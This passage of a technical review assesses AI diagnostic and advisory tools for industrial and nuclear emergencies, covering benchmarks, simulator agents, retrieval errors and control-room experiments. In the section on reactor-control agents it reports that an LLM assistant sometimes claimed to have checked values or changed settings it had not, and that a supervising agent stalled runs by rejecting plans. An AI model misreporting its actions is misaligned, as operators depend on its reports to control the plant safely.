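| Flagged cases then corrected | 6 | 13 |
| Wrong diagnoses that passed the check | 26 | 3 |

The check never flagged a correct diagnosis. It caught 81% of the second network's errors but only 21% of the first's, so its value seems to depend heavily on the model, although the numbers are small. Re-diagnosis cannot help with an event that none of the 19 known procedures covers, because the second-best answer is always another of those procedures.

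### Tests on plant data

Almost all of these reactor results come from simulators, because accident data from real plants are scarce. Yun, Jiang and colleagues note in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients* that current detectors should work best at steady full power, because nuclear plants have extensive records of that state. In an emergency, the plant is no longer operating steadily, and few records of such conditions exist.

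One way around the shortage is to train on normal data alone and flag departures from it. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble compared three such methods on real readings from the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, taken in 2014 and 2018. The four-year gap is useful because a detector may mistake ordinary ageing for a fault. The fault was fouling of the screens that protect the cooling-water pumps, a maintenance problem that develops much more slowly than an accident.

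Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, compared the effects of sensor faults and changes in the process itself on seven models trained only on normal operation. The models estimated the concentration of mining waste in a 50-metre thickening tank in Nanjing, China. Sensor faults such as a biased pressure gauge raised one recurrent network's error almost 90-fold, but XGBoost's by less than a tenth. When the process changed in ways the sensors barely registered, such as a failure in the dosing of a treatment chemical, all seven models, including XGBoost, did about equally badly, with errors hundreds of times the recurrent network's normal level.

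Zong and colleagues added a language model that reads maintenance records and shift logs and suggests what has changed. A separate program then makes a limited correction to the estimate. This cut the error from hidden changes by about 20%. When the evidence is thin, the system returns the original model's estimate instead of withholding an estimate. This is safer than a bold guess, but the operator still gets a number that may be far off.

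### Faults that the tests leave out

Choi and Lee broke one sensor at a time, as did Brandt and colleagues. In a real emergency, several may be faulty at once. If each of 41 sensors had an independent 1% chance of being faulty, nearly one in five of the emergencies with any faulty sensor would have at least two. Shared equipment makes multiple faults more likely. In the MAST records, two instruments depended on the same trigger, and in every run that Gupta sampled they had exactly the same share of data missing. Missforest would have difficulty imputing the missing data from such a pair if each instrument was the best predictor of the other. Windmann and colleagues corrupted several channels at once, up to half of them for most faults and all of them for missing data, but they used only one type of fault at a time.

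The injected faults were also unrelated to the accident. At Fukushima, heat from the damaged reactor emptied the gauge's pipes, so the reading failed because the accident was severe. The same heat could affect neighbouring instruments, leaving fewer sound readings for detecting or correcting the fault. Gupta's test of sensors failing just before a disruption is the closest to these conditions, and it reduced the recurrent network's performance the most.

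Finally, the models' diagnoses had no effect on the simulated accidents. Choi and Lee assumed that operators did nothing during the 15 minutes, and Windmann and colleagues excluded feedback from their scoring. In a plant, acting on a wrong diagnosis changes later readings, as in the earlier cooling-water example. These tests therefore did not measure how well a model diagnoses a plant after operators have acted on its advice.

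## Benchmark tests of language models on emergency knowledge

Language models can take in questions and documents as well as instrument readings, so researchers mostly test them by asking them questions and counting the correct answers. Two such tests are relevant to industrial emergencies. One covers chemical spills and fires, and the other covers the engineering that US reactor operators have to learn. A few smaller studies have a language model advise on or run a simulated plant.

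### Chemical emergencies

*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether six language models could help first responders at a chemical accident. Its three tasks drew on the 1,035 hazardous chemicals in the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, the manual that US responders carry.

In the first task, the models translated between different names for the same chemical. These included systematic names, such as a molecular formula, and everyday labels that a responder sees or hears, such as a common name or the four-digit UN number on a lorry's placard. In the second task, each question named a chemical and an incident and asked about one part of the response, such as evacuation or first aid. The guidebook's advice served as the correct answer. The third task consisted of 865 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes on hazardous materials.

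| Model | Systematic names | Everyday names and numbers | Response recommendations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 68.0% | 52.7% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 93.1% | 67.3% | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| Med42 (70B) | 88.7% | 61.9% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.2% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 60.0% |
| ChemLLM (7B) | 79.9% | 56.8% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 93.7% | 60.0% | 42.7% | 49.0% |

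GPT-4o did best overall. ChemLLM came last on the exam despite being trained on 7 million chemistry questions and answers, so specialist training did not guarantee a good result. All six models did much better with systematic names, which follow rules, than with everyday names, which have to be memorized. The comparison is not quite even, because the models got a worked example and room to reason only for the systematic names, but the everyday names are the ones that matter at the roadside. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a simple program with a copy of the guidebook could match UN numbers to common names without error.

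Many recommendations depend on a number, such as an evacuation distance of 330 feet. Where the guidebook gave a number, the models gave one of the right kind, such as a length or a time, in only 20% of cases. For those answers, Surana and colleagues calculated the mean absolute relative error:

MARE = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ| / y

Here y is the guidebook's value, ŷ is the model's value and n is the number of answers. GPT-4o had the lowest error, 2.0, meaning its values were off by twice the true value on average. If the true distance is 330 feet, advising 990 feet gives an error of 2.0. ChemLLM's error was 120, and the researchers inspected its answers and found that it tended to overestimate.

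This measure penalises overestimating a distance more than underestimating it, even though underestimates are more dangerous. Advising 33 feet instead of 330 gives an error of 0.9, and advising no evacuation gives only 1.0. A model that always answered "zero" would therefore have scored better than GPT-4o. The measure also ignores answers that gave no number, although these are no more useful to a responder who needs a distance.

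Another language model marked the recommendations, giving each one 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4o's 52.7% is its average mark, so the share of its answers that were fully right could be anywhere from 5% to 53%. The marking model came from the same family as the top-scoring model. It is listed as GPT-4-Turbo in the main text but as GPT-4o in an appendix, and if the appendix is correct, GPT-4o would have marked its own answers.

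To check the judge, one of the researchers, an emergency medical technician with hazardous-materials training, marked a sample of 96 answers. For GPT-4o, the judge and the technician gave almost the same average, 69.3% and 68.8%, but they agreed on only 76% of the individual answers. Their disagreements cancelled out, so the average is more reliable than any single mark. The sample was also unlike the full test, as the judge gave Phi-4 an average of 86.5% in the sample and 25.2% in the full test. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the judge marked the other answers.

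All six models date from 2024. Language models have improved greatly since then, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. A rerun would also need a better error measure and an independent judge.

### The reactor operator examination

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* tests models on 14 real papers from the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the NRC ran until 2021 as one part of operator licensing. Each paper has 50 four-choice questions on subjects such as reactor theory and thermodynamics. Models are held to the same pass mark as human candidates, which is 80% with no rounding up.

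The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters that runs on a single workstation. They also fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question bank, with explanations written by a larger Google model. Some runs used retrieval, in which a search program gave the model four passages from US government engineering handbooks along with each question.

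| Set-up | Questions right | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Untuned, with whole sections retrieved | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Untuned, with fixed-length passages retrieved | 62.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with whole sections retrieved | 77.6% | 5 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with fixed-length passages retrieved | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

The average over all questions can mislead, because a candidate passes or fails one exam paper at a time. The best set-up passed only three of the seven papers on pressurised-water reactors but five of the seven on boiling-water reactors. Yet it got 80.2% of the pressurised-water questions right and 79.3% of the boiling-water ones, which would suggest a pass in the first subject and a fail in the second. A score of 68% on one paper had pulled the boiling-water average down.

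Passing eight of 14 papers does not show that a model is reliable, because we would expect the same result from a model right on the 80% pass mark. With an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, a model would pass a 50-question paper only 58% of the time. To pass 99% of papers, it would need to get about 90% of questions right.

The results on the low-scoring paper suggest a risk of fine-tuning. The untuned model scored about four points below its boiling-water average on that paper, while the best fine-tuned set-up scored 11 points below its own average. The researchers suspect that the training questions covered the paper's topics poorly. An operator would get no warning of such a gap unless the developers had looked for it.

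The researchers left out closed models, which run only on their developers' computers. There are good reasons to install an open model instead, since utilities and national laboratories often cannot send plant documents to an outside company, and regulators want to inspect a tool's weights, training data and document index. But leaving out closed models means the study provides no evidence about how well the strongest models would do.

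The main limitation for emergencies is that the exam contains no questions on emergency operating procedures, a plant's technical specifications or the rules at a particular site. Human candidates must also pass a separate written exam for their own plant and an operating test, and the model took neither.

### Advising on a simulated plant

The agents in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* have a task closer to an operator's. The system, EvoTaskTree, uses GPT-4o. Given a description of a nuclear accident, it works out the possible variants, lists in order the safeguards that decide the outcome, and recommends what the operators should do. For each new case, it looks up the most similar earlier case it got right and the most similar one it got wrong.

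EvoTaskTree's reported accuracy of up to 100% comes from only three test cases on the first task. A tool that was wrong 63% of the time would still get all three right about one time in 20. On each of the other two tasks, EvoTaskTree got six of seven cases right. A tool that was wrong half the time would do at least as well on one of these tasks about one time in 16.

Most of the improvement in the recommendations came from better instructions. GPT-4o got at most one of the seven right when the researchers only described the task, and five when they also gave it a detailed role. The store of past cases added one more. The agents started from a written account that named the accident, so they did not have to diagnose it from readings.

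*LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes a language model connected to a simulator of a small pressurised-water reactor. When an operator types a request, the model calls ready-made functions that read values, change settings or run a separate neural network to diagnose faults. The model and a person each heated up the simulated reactor ten times, and the model was about 7% faster and also more consistent.

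While following a written procedure for a routine job, the assistant sometimes reported that it had checked a value or changed a setting when it had done neither. It carried out the step when the operator repeated the instruction. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way. Software can avoid this by confirming each step from the plant's readings instead of the language model's report.

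In *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) added plant documents to this kind of assistant. They tried it on an abnormal concentration of boron, which reactors use to control the nuclear reaction, and had it write a new procedure modelled on one in the manual. Such demonstrations show that an assistant can do a task, but repeated runs are needed to measure how often it fails.

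*Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two GPT-4o systems on tripping and restarting a simulated reactor, a task with 26 steps and 66 separate actions. Over 100 trials each, a single agent had a completion rate of 66.12%, and a team of three agents, in which a "leader" had to approve each plan, reached 78.46%. These figures are probably averages of how much of the task each run completed, since a count of complete runs out of 100 would give whole numbers.

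An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long procedure. One that got each action right 99% of the time would complete all 66 actions without a mistake in only about half its runs. The leader agent stopped some wrong plans before they reached the simulator, but it sometimes kept rejecting plans until the run stalled. The trials included a reactor trip but no emergency procedures.

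*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* describes an AI adviser for a physical set of electrically heated water loops and includes one question with GPT-4o's answer. The loops were idle, the operator wanted more power, and a computer model of the loops had forecast the conditions after the increase. GPT-4o compared the current readings with that forecast and concluded that the heaters were "not operating at the required power level". There was no shortfall, because nobody had turned the power up yet.

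GPT-4o also repeated the forecast of 5.33 kilowatts of heating as the target, when the true figure was 5.0. The same forecast put the electrical output 42% too low, but the question sent to GPT-4o did not include the output figure. A language model that receives a bad forecast without other evidence has little chance of correcting it, so forecast errors can also propagate through the model's advice. The researchers write that the adviser flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows, but they don't say how many they tried. They also write that it gave instructions to raise power in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, but the printed answer only recommends a gradual change.

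Some developers give the language model a smaller role. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* describes a design in which a separate program, PRO-AID, finds the fault and GPT-4 explains it to the operator. An invented explanation then cannot change the diagnosis, though it could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Other developers are giving the model more to do. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes AROMA-GPT, an agent from the testbed's university that is meant to supervise and control advanced reactors.

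### How retrieval goes wrong

Developers use retrieval so that a model can work from the plant's documents instead of what it learned in training. A program splits the documents into passages, finds the ones that best match the question and adds them to the question. The answer can then be wrong because the program picked the wrong passage, the passage is out of date, or the model misreads it.

Newer models still often cite the wrong passage. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Nuclear Compliance*, asked four models 220 questions about an IAEA safety standard and checked which clause each answer cited. An answer earned one point for citing the exact clause and half a point for citing a different clause under the right requirement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 0.62, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 0.46. Because the averages include half points, even the best model may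 have cited the exact clause in as few as 24% of its answers. The ranking is less informative than the overall level of the scores, because each developer's models used a different search tool and a low score could be due to poor search.

Industrial plants have many documents that differ in only a few details. Staff at Freeport mixed up two similar sets of pipes, and a search program that compares wording could also mix up the procedures for those pipes.

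Retrieved text can also make answers worse. In the reactor exam study, fixed-length passages raised the untuned model's score on text-only questions from 47% to 62%, but lowered its score on questions with a diagram from 71% to 63%. The search program gave the model only the handbooks' text, not their diagrams. Retrieving whole sections worked better than retrieving fixed-length passages before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, so developers need to test retrieval again whenever they change the model.

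A correct passage may no longer apply because the document library holds an old revision or the plant has changed since the procedure was written. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*, point out that equipment can become unavailable between planning and action. Their system checks each step against the plant's current state just before carrying it out. In one constructed example, it blocked a step that needed broken equipment and substituted another device.

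If the search finds nothing relevant in the manual, however, their system has the language model write its own step. The new step goes through the same checks, but this is a poor default for an emergency because the operator receives an invented step that no document supports. The checks also rely on plant readings, so a false reading could let a bad step through.

Misread numbers are harder to spot because the source itself is correct. The guidebook gives distances in both metres and feet, and a model that mixed them up could turn 100 metres into 100 feet, less than a third of the distance. The fixed-length passages in the exam study were 1,000 characters long, short enough to separate a table from its headings or a pressure limit from the conditions in which it applies. A model can also read a number correctly but later fail to use it. In the single-agent trials of Cha and colleagues, as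 the conversation grew, the agent stopped using limits it had retrieved early on, and this was the main cause of failure.

These errors compound. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, the passage is current 98% of the time, and the model reads the number correctly 95% of the time, the operator gets the right number about 84% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Ordinary code can reduce this risk by checking revision dates and copying numbers with their units from the source.

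Checking the source is the usual safeguard. Liu, a Texas A&M researcher, says users of a tool that searches NRC documents "just need to verify". That is reasonable in an office, but an operator may not have time to find and read the original page during an upset.

### Knowing the material and giving safe advice

Benchmark questions usually supply the facts that a crew would have to find out. ChEmREF names the chemical, and EvoTaskTree's cases name the accident. In a real emergency, establishing these facts is much of the crew's work, and some of the evidence may be false.

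Exams also reward guessing. The NRC gives no marks for a blank, so a candidate loses nothing by guessing. On an exam with four choices per question, a model could score about 80% by knowing 73% of the answers and guessing the rest. In an emergency, a confident guess can be worse than no answer, because the crew may act on it.

Vyas and Mercangöz found that even a correct diagnosis can lead to bad advice. The right action depends on how much time is left and what the crew has already done, which multiple-choice questions rarely test.

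A more useful benchmark would borrow from fault injection and give the model the same emergency twice, once with true readings and once with a false one. Texas City would make a good case. The question would include the falling level reading, the silent alarm and the flows in and out of the tower, with no hint that the reading was wrong. A model might correctly explain how the level transmitter works and still advise the crew to keep filling. The safe answer would be to stop the feed until someone had confirmed the level another way.

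Developers would have to change the names and numbers, because the accident is famous and a model may have learned the official report. The scoring should count dangerous errors separately from overcautious ones and give some credit for saying that the readings conflict. Even this test would not measure whether an operator reading the model's answer while alarms are sounding would believe it.

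## Simulator experiments with people, including when the advice is wrong

To study how people use AI advice, researchers put them in a simulated control room, simulate a fault in the plant and record what they do. A team based mainly at universities in Dublin and Turin did this for a formaldehyde plant. The advice made people faster at the easier problems but hardly helped with the hardest one, and it may have left them with a poorer understanding of what was happening in the plant. In the US, researchers have tested nuclear operators with false readings and with different degrees of automation.

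### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. All had a list of alarms and on-screen procedures. Of these, 23 worked without AI advice, and the other 25 also had an on-screen box showing the fault and the recommended response. Each session lasted two hours, one for training and one for three scenarios.

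| Scenario | What fails | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic pressure control in the methanol tank | Set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand |
| 2 | The tank's main nitrogen supply | Switch to the backup, and slow the methanol pump while it starts |
| 3 | Temperature control in the heat recovery section | Call the supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating |

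In the first two scenarios, the pump keeps drawing methanol out of the tank while too little nitrogen replaces it, so the pressure falls. The third is harder because it sets off a flood of alarms and nobody can fix the fault from the control room. Participants had to keep the reactor safe until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator was supposed to have made the repair.

### How the adviser worked

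The adviser used an influence diagram, the kind of probabilistic model described earlier. It first looked for observations that did not fit together, using a measure called conflict:

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the observations. The top line is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom line is how often they would occur together according to the diagram. A result above zero suggests that something is wrong.

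The following numbers for scenario 1 are made up. Automatic control is on 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, so if the two were unrelated they would coincide 9% of the time. In the diagram they coincide only 1% of the time, because automatic control normally keeps the flow up. The ratio is 9 and its natural logarithm is 2.2, so the adviser flags a conflict. It then tries adding a fault. If the valve's control fails 2% of the time, and all three conditions hold together 0.9% of the time, the ratio becomes (0.09 × 0.02) / 0.009 = 0.2 and the logarithm −1.6. Adding the fault has removed the conflict, so the adviser reports the fault.

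A false low reading from the flow sensor would create the same conflict. The faults that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe are all in the plant's control and supply equipment, so their adviser would probably have attributed the reading to a valve fault.

Once it had a diagnosis, the adviser predicted the plant's state minute by minute for the next ten minutes and looked for the actions with the highest expected utility. The utilities were costs, such as about $1 million for an exploding tank. The diagram works with ranges instead of exact values, so its advice in scenario 1 was to turn off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which had learned to control the plant by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), narrowed this to 5.6.

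Nobody can easily inspect how such a learned controller reaches its answer, so the designers showed participants only the diagram's range whenever the controller's value fell outside it. This is a sensible check on wild values, but it does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagram would then supply the wrong range.

The adviser's first diagnosis in scenario 2 was wrong. It attributed the problem to the valve's control, as in scenario 1, but ten seconds later it found that the conflict remained and switched to the correct diagnosis, a failure of the main supply. Participants with AI took just over a minute on average to make their first move, so most of them had probably not acted on the wrong diagnosis. Their times varied widely, though, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not report separately on anyone who did act on it.

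### Speed, errors and workload

The performance results come from 21 people in each group. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Scenario | First action, no AI | First action, with AI | Response, no AI | Response, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2 | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3 | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The first action was usually switching a control from automatic to manual. The AI group took its first action significantly sooner in scenarios 1 and 2, but not in scenario 3. Its response time was significantly shorter only in scenario 2, where response time meant the time taken to switch to the backup supply.

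In scenario 3, a shorter response time may be worse. The team's 2025 follow-up, *Managing the unexpected*, defines response time as survival time, or how long the participant kept the reactor's temperature under control. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, the AI group lost control about 108 seconds earlier on average. That difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think the advice helped.

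Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with AI in the first two scenarios. This rating adds little to the times, because they graded participants by how quickly the low-pressure alarm cleared. The fastest quarter counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor", so someone who calmly recovered the plant in an average time could be graded "poor".

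The follow-up counted failures more directly, by checking whether the plant shut down or the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly with and without AI in any of the three scenarios, though the consequences in scenario 2 were less serious with AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this adviser made people faster, but much weaker evidence that it kept them from failing.

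Some of the extra speed probably came from an earlier warning. According to Abbas and colleagues, the adviser could identify the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded, while the group without it had to wait for the alarm. An early alarm with no diagnosis or recommendation might have given much of the same benefit. The experiment did not test such an alarm, so we cannot tell how much the advice itself contributed.

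Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score did not differ between the groups. Frustration was lower with AI, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude from this that the adviser reduced workload. However, if the six ratings are independent, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant even when AI has no effect on any of them.

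The paper also points to a lower heart rate in the AI group. Only 31 people had usable smartwatch data, and the difference was borderline on one statistical test and not significant on another. The watches also measured skin temperature and sweating, which showed no significant difference. A fairer summary is that people with AI may have been less frustrated but did not find the work easier.

### What happened to situation awareness

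Situation awareness is how well a person perceives, understands and can predict the state of the plant. The researchers measured it in two ways. During each scenario, an observer asked participants three questions about what was happening and what they expected to happen next. After each scenario, participants filled in a questionnaire about matters such as how complex the situation had seemed and how much spare attention they had.

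The questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups. On the live questions, the AI group scored significantly lower overall and on monitoring the plant and intervening, but the difference in planning was not significant. Live questions are the better measure in principle, because people who never noticed something cannot report that they missed it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the AI group relied too much on the advice, whereas people who worked through the procedures took longer but understood more.

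However, the two groups did not get the same test. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list the questions in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*. Observers asked most participants which alarm they would verify first and why, but they asked the AI group, "What is the AI decision support system about?" For the second question, they asked the AI group about the suggestion and the other group about the cause of an alarm. Observers also put the first question to the AI group as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth minute for many others.

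Someone questioned in the second minute has had less time to work out what is going on. The lower scores could reflect poorer awareness, earlier questioning, different questions or a mixture of these. Some participants also found the questions intrusive because the simulator kept running while they answered, so the measurement may have added to their workload.

In a companion paper, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiments and reached two opposite conclusions about awareness, which makes the result even less clear.

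| | Mietkiewicz and colleagues | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Compared the groups on each measure with significance tests | Averaged the three scenarios into one score per person |
| Live questions | Lower with AI | Lower with AI |
| Questionnaire | No significant difference | Lower with AI |
| Stated conclusion | Awareness fell | Abstract and conclusion: it rose. Results and discussion: it fell |

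The companion paper concludes that the questionnaire and eye-tracking data show an increase. But in its own results the AI group scored lower on the questionnaire, and the eye tracking measured only where people looked and for how long. People with AI looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, which is weak evidence of whether they understood the plant.

Even the lower questionnaire score is hard to interpret. The formula that Abbas and colleagues print defines the score as the demands of the situation minus the attention a person had available, so a lower score could mean only that the task was easier. Neither paper supports the claim that awareness improved, and the evidence is consistent with either a real fall in awareness or no reliable change.

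In the companion paper, participants who stayed closer to the adviser's recommended values tended to score higher on the live questions, which fits badly with the idea that people relied too much on the advice. This is a correlation in a small group, and Abbas and colleagues do not list it among the results that passed a stricter test for chance findings. Perhaps the people who understood the plant best could also follow the advice accurately.

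The earlier draft of this paper also calls for caution, because Abbas and colleagues reported better overall performance without AI in its results section and the opposite in its discussion. Throughout the published version, they report better performance with AI.

### Comparing AI with simpler aids

*Managing the unexpected* covers 92 people in four groups of 23, with usable data from 87. Two of the groups appear to be largely the same people as in the 2024 comparison, so the paper does not independently confirm the earlier results. It is useful because it compares AI with cheaper improvements. The first group had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. Each later group had one more aid than the one before, and the table shows the main significant differences each aid made.

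| Aid added | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms ranked by importance | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures |
| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response | Fewer poor results, but also fewer optimal ones | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice | Fewer alarms, faster first action and recovery | More accurate, faster, fewer alarms, less serious consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

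AI made the largest difference in the first two scenarios, even for people who already had the other aids. In the third, the closest to a real emergency, its only significant effect was on how many alarms people acknowledged, and ranking the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced failures.

That last finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers ran 31 tests for that comparison alone, and one or two would probably have come out significant by chance. People with ranked alarms also set the cooling less accurately in scenario 3 than those without. Even so, a plant owner with a badly organised alarm list should probably fix it before buying an AI adviser, since this experiment gave no evidence that the adviser would make up for a poor list.

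### How participants used the advice

According to the observers in Amazu and colleagues' study, several people did not notice the AI's suggestion at first. Others skipped essential steps while following it and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure properly.

Participants also had trouble following the AI and the procedure together. The AI gave a shortened set of steps, fitted to the current state of the plant, so its wording and order differed from the full procedure. Some participants thought the two disagreed, became confused and stopped using the AI. They were rejecting good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias but can be just as harmful.

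Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the suggestions until an operator asks for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. They did not test this. Hiding the suggestions might protect operators' understanding of the plant, but it would lose some of the speed that was the adviser's clearest benefit.

The observers also saw mistakes unrelated to AI. One participant shut down the whole plant while trying to close a window, because the two buttons were the same shade of blue. In scenario 3, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. A box of text on a second screen was unlikely to hold their attention during an alarm flood when a supervisor's direct instruction had not.

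The scenario 3 results led Abbas and colleagues to propose that software could take over when an operator seems likely to fail, if the operator confirms. They trained a statistical model to detect likely failure from the plant's readings, the alarms and the operator's clicks, and report 95.8% accuracy for scenario 3. They identified the model's warning state by checking which participants had failed, so predicting failure in new people would be a harder test. The confirmation step would also be a weak safeguard, because an operator overwhelmed by alarms is poorly placed to judge whether the software should take control.

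### False readings in a nuclear simulator

The formaldehyde adviser always worked from true readings. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) instead studied operators who had no AI and some false indicators. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories, wanted to know how a cyber-attack on the displays would affect a crew. They had in mind Stuxnet, an attack on an Iranian nuclear site, discovered in 2010, that showed normal readings while it interfered with the equipment.

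The experiment used a full-scale simulator of a pressurised-water reactor at Idaho National Laboratory and one crew of two licensed operators. In one simulated accident, two valves that should stay shut opened over 20 seconds and let high-pressure coolant into pipes not built for it. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew faced each accident once with true indicators and twice with indicators falsely showing normal conditions. Unrelated faults between these runs kept the crew from guessing what was coming.

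The reactor core had enough cooling in every run. The operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly whether the indicators were true or false. The operators noticed that some readings did not respond to their actions as they should have, joked that it might be a cyber-attack, and said that one run reminded them of Three Mile Island.

The operators' explanation of how they coped is more useful than the ratings. They said their job is to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe, and that diagnosis normally waits until the plant is stable. On the first day they tried to work out what had gone wrong, but later they went back to following the procedures. This supports the IAEA's preference for symptom-based procedures. It also raises a doubt about diagnostic AI in nuclear plants, since these operators did not think they needed an early diagnosis.

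The study is a pilot, and its good result may be due in large part to the plant's automatic safety systems, which acted in some of the runs. There were also only four successes with false indicators, which would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% even if they had been independent. The same two people took part in all four, and they always saw the version with true indicators first, when they were still learning to use the simulator. That unfamiliarity probably explains why they rated one of the accidents as more work with true indicators than with false ones.

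The test differed from a real control room in ways that could have helped or hurt the crew. A normal shift has at least three operators, and the two participants said five is typical. They also had nobody to send into the plant to read a local gauge, an obvious way to check a doubtful reading.

### Students and licensed operators

Licensed operators are scarce and expensive to take off shift, so many experiments, including the formaldehyde study, use students. A 2012 experiment tested software that helps nuclear operators choose the right procedure for an abnormal event. According to Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors with it and decided 25% faster. It is unclear whether such results would hold for people who do the job every day.

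The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined this question in its own simulator research. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, followed by a fourth with formerly licensed operators, partly on a full-scale simulator. It reports that the fourth experiment further validated the earlier findings, which gives some support for using novices, at least for simple tasks.

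The experiment gives less support for using novices to study decisions. Experienced operators can reach a good outcome by many different routes, which makes their results hard to compare. The researchers therefore had a formerly licensed operator from their own team act as the crew's supervisor, so that every participant went through much the same steps. This made the results easier to compare, but it also removed many of the choices in which experience would show. A novice and an expert may read a gauge equally well when told which one to read, yet differ greatly in whether they would question a recommendation.

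Evidence from the formaldehyde plant is mixed on whether more experienced people rely less on the AI. Abbas and colleagues closely examined the eye movements of a handful of participants and noticed that those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least experience followed the AI. Across the wider group, however, people who were more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more and rated it as more helpful. Almost none of the participants had worked as operators, so neither pattern is strong evidence of how a crew with 20 years on the same plant would behave.

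The regulator later ran experiments on how much the automation should do by itself, in which three-person crews worked through simulated emergency operating procedures. Under "management by consent", the automation acts only after the operator agrees, which is close to decision support. Under "management by exception", it acts unless the operator objects. Watkins and colleagues found that management by exception sped up some tasks but did not reliably reduce workload, and in some cases it increased the sense of time pressure. Operators may feel more hurried when they have to object in time than when they decide when to start.

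The participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Their prior trust mattered more, because it predicted how they used the automation and what they thought of it. People who expect automation to be perfect may respond to it differently from people who do not. An average across operators could therefore hide the fact that some accept nearly everything and others very little.

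### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. Operators make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the software failed to flag. The supervisors at Buncefield made something like an error of omission when they waited for an alarm that could not sound, although they relied on an ordinary gauge.

The formaldehyde experiments cannot show how often operators make either mistake, because the researchers treated the advice as correct except during those ten seconds in scenario 2. Their closest measure is the gap between the value a participant chose and the value the adviser recommended. Abbas and colleagues count any gap as error, so a participant who rightly refused bad advice would score worse than one who followed it.

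The Idaho operators had false readings but no adviser, so none of these studies deliberately gave a crew a recommendation based on a false reading. The 20% catch rate used for that case in the earlier probability calculation is therefore still an assumption.

A direct test would need three groups facing the same emergency. Suppose, hypothetically, that each group had 100 operators:

| Group | Operators who take a wrong action |
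|---|---|
| No advice | 30 |
| Correct advice | 10 |
| Wrong advice | 55 |

About 30 of the 55 operators who acted wrongly in the last group would have done so anyway, so the effect of the wrong advice is the difference, 25 percentage points. The first group is needed to separate automation bias from the difficulty of the problem.

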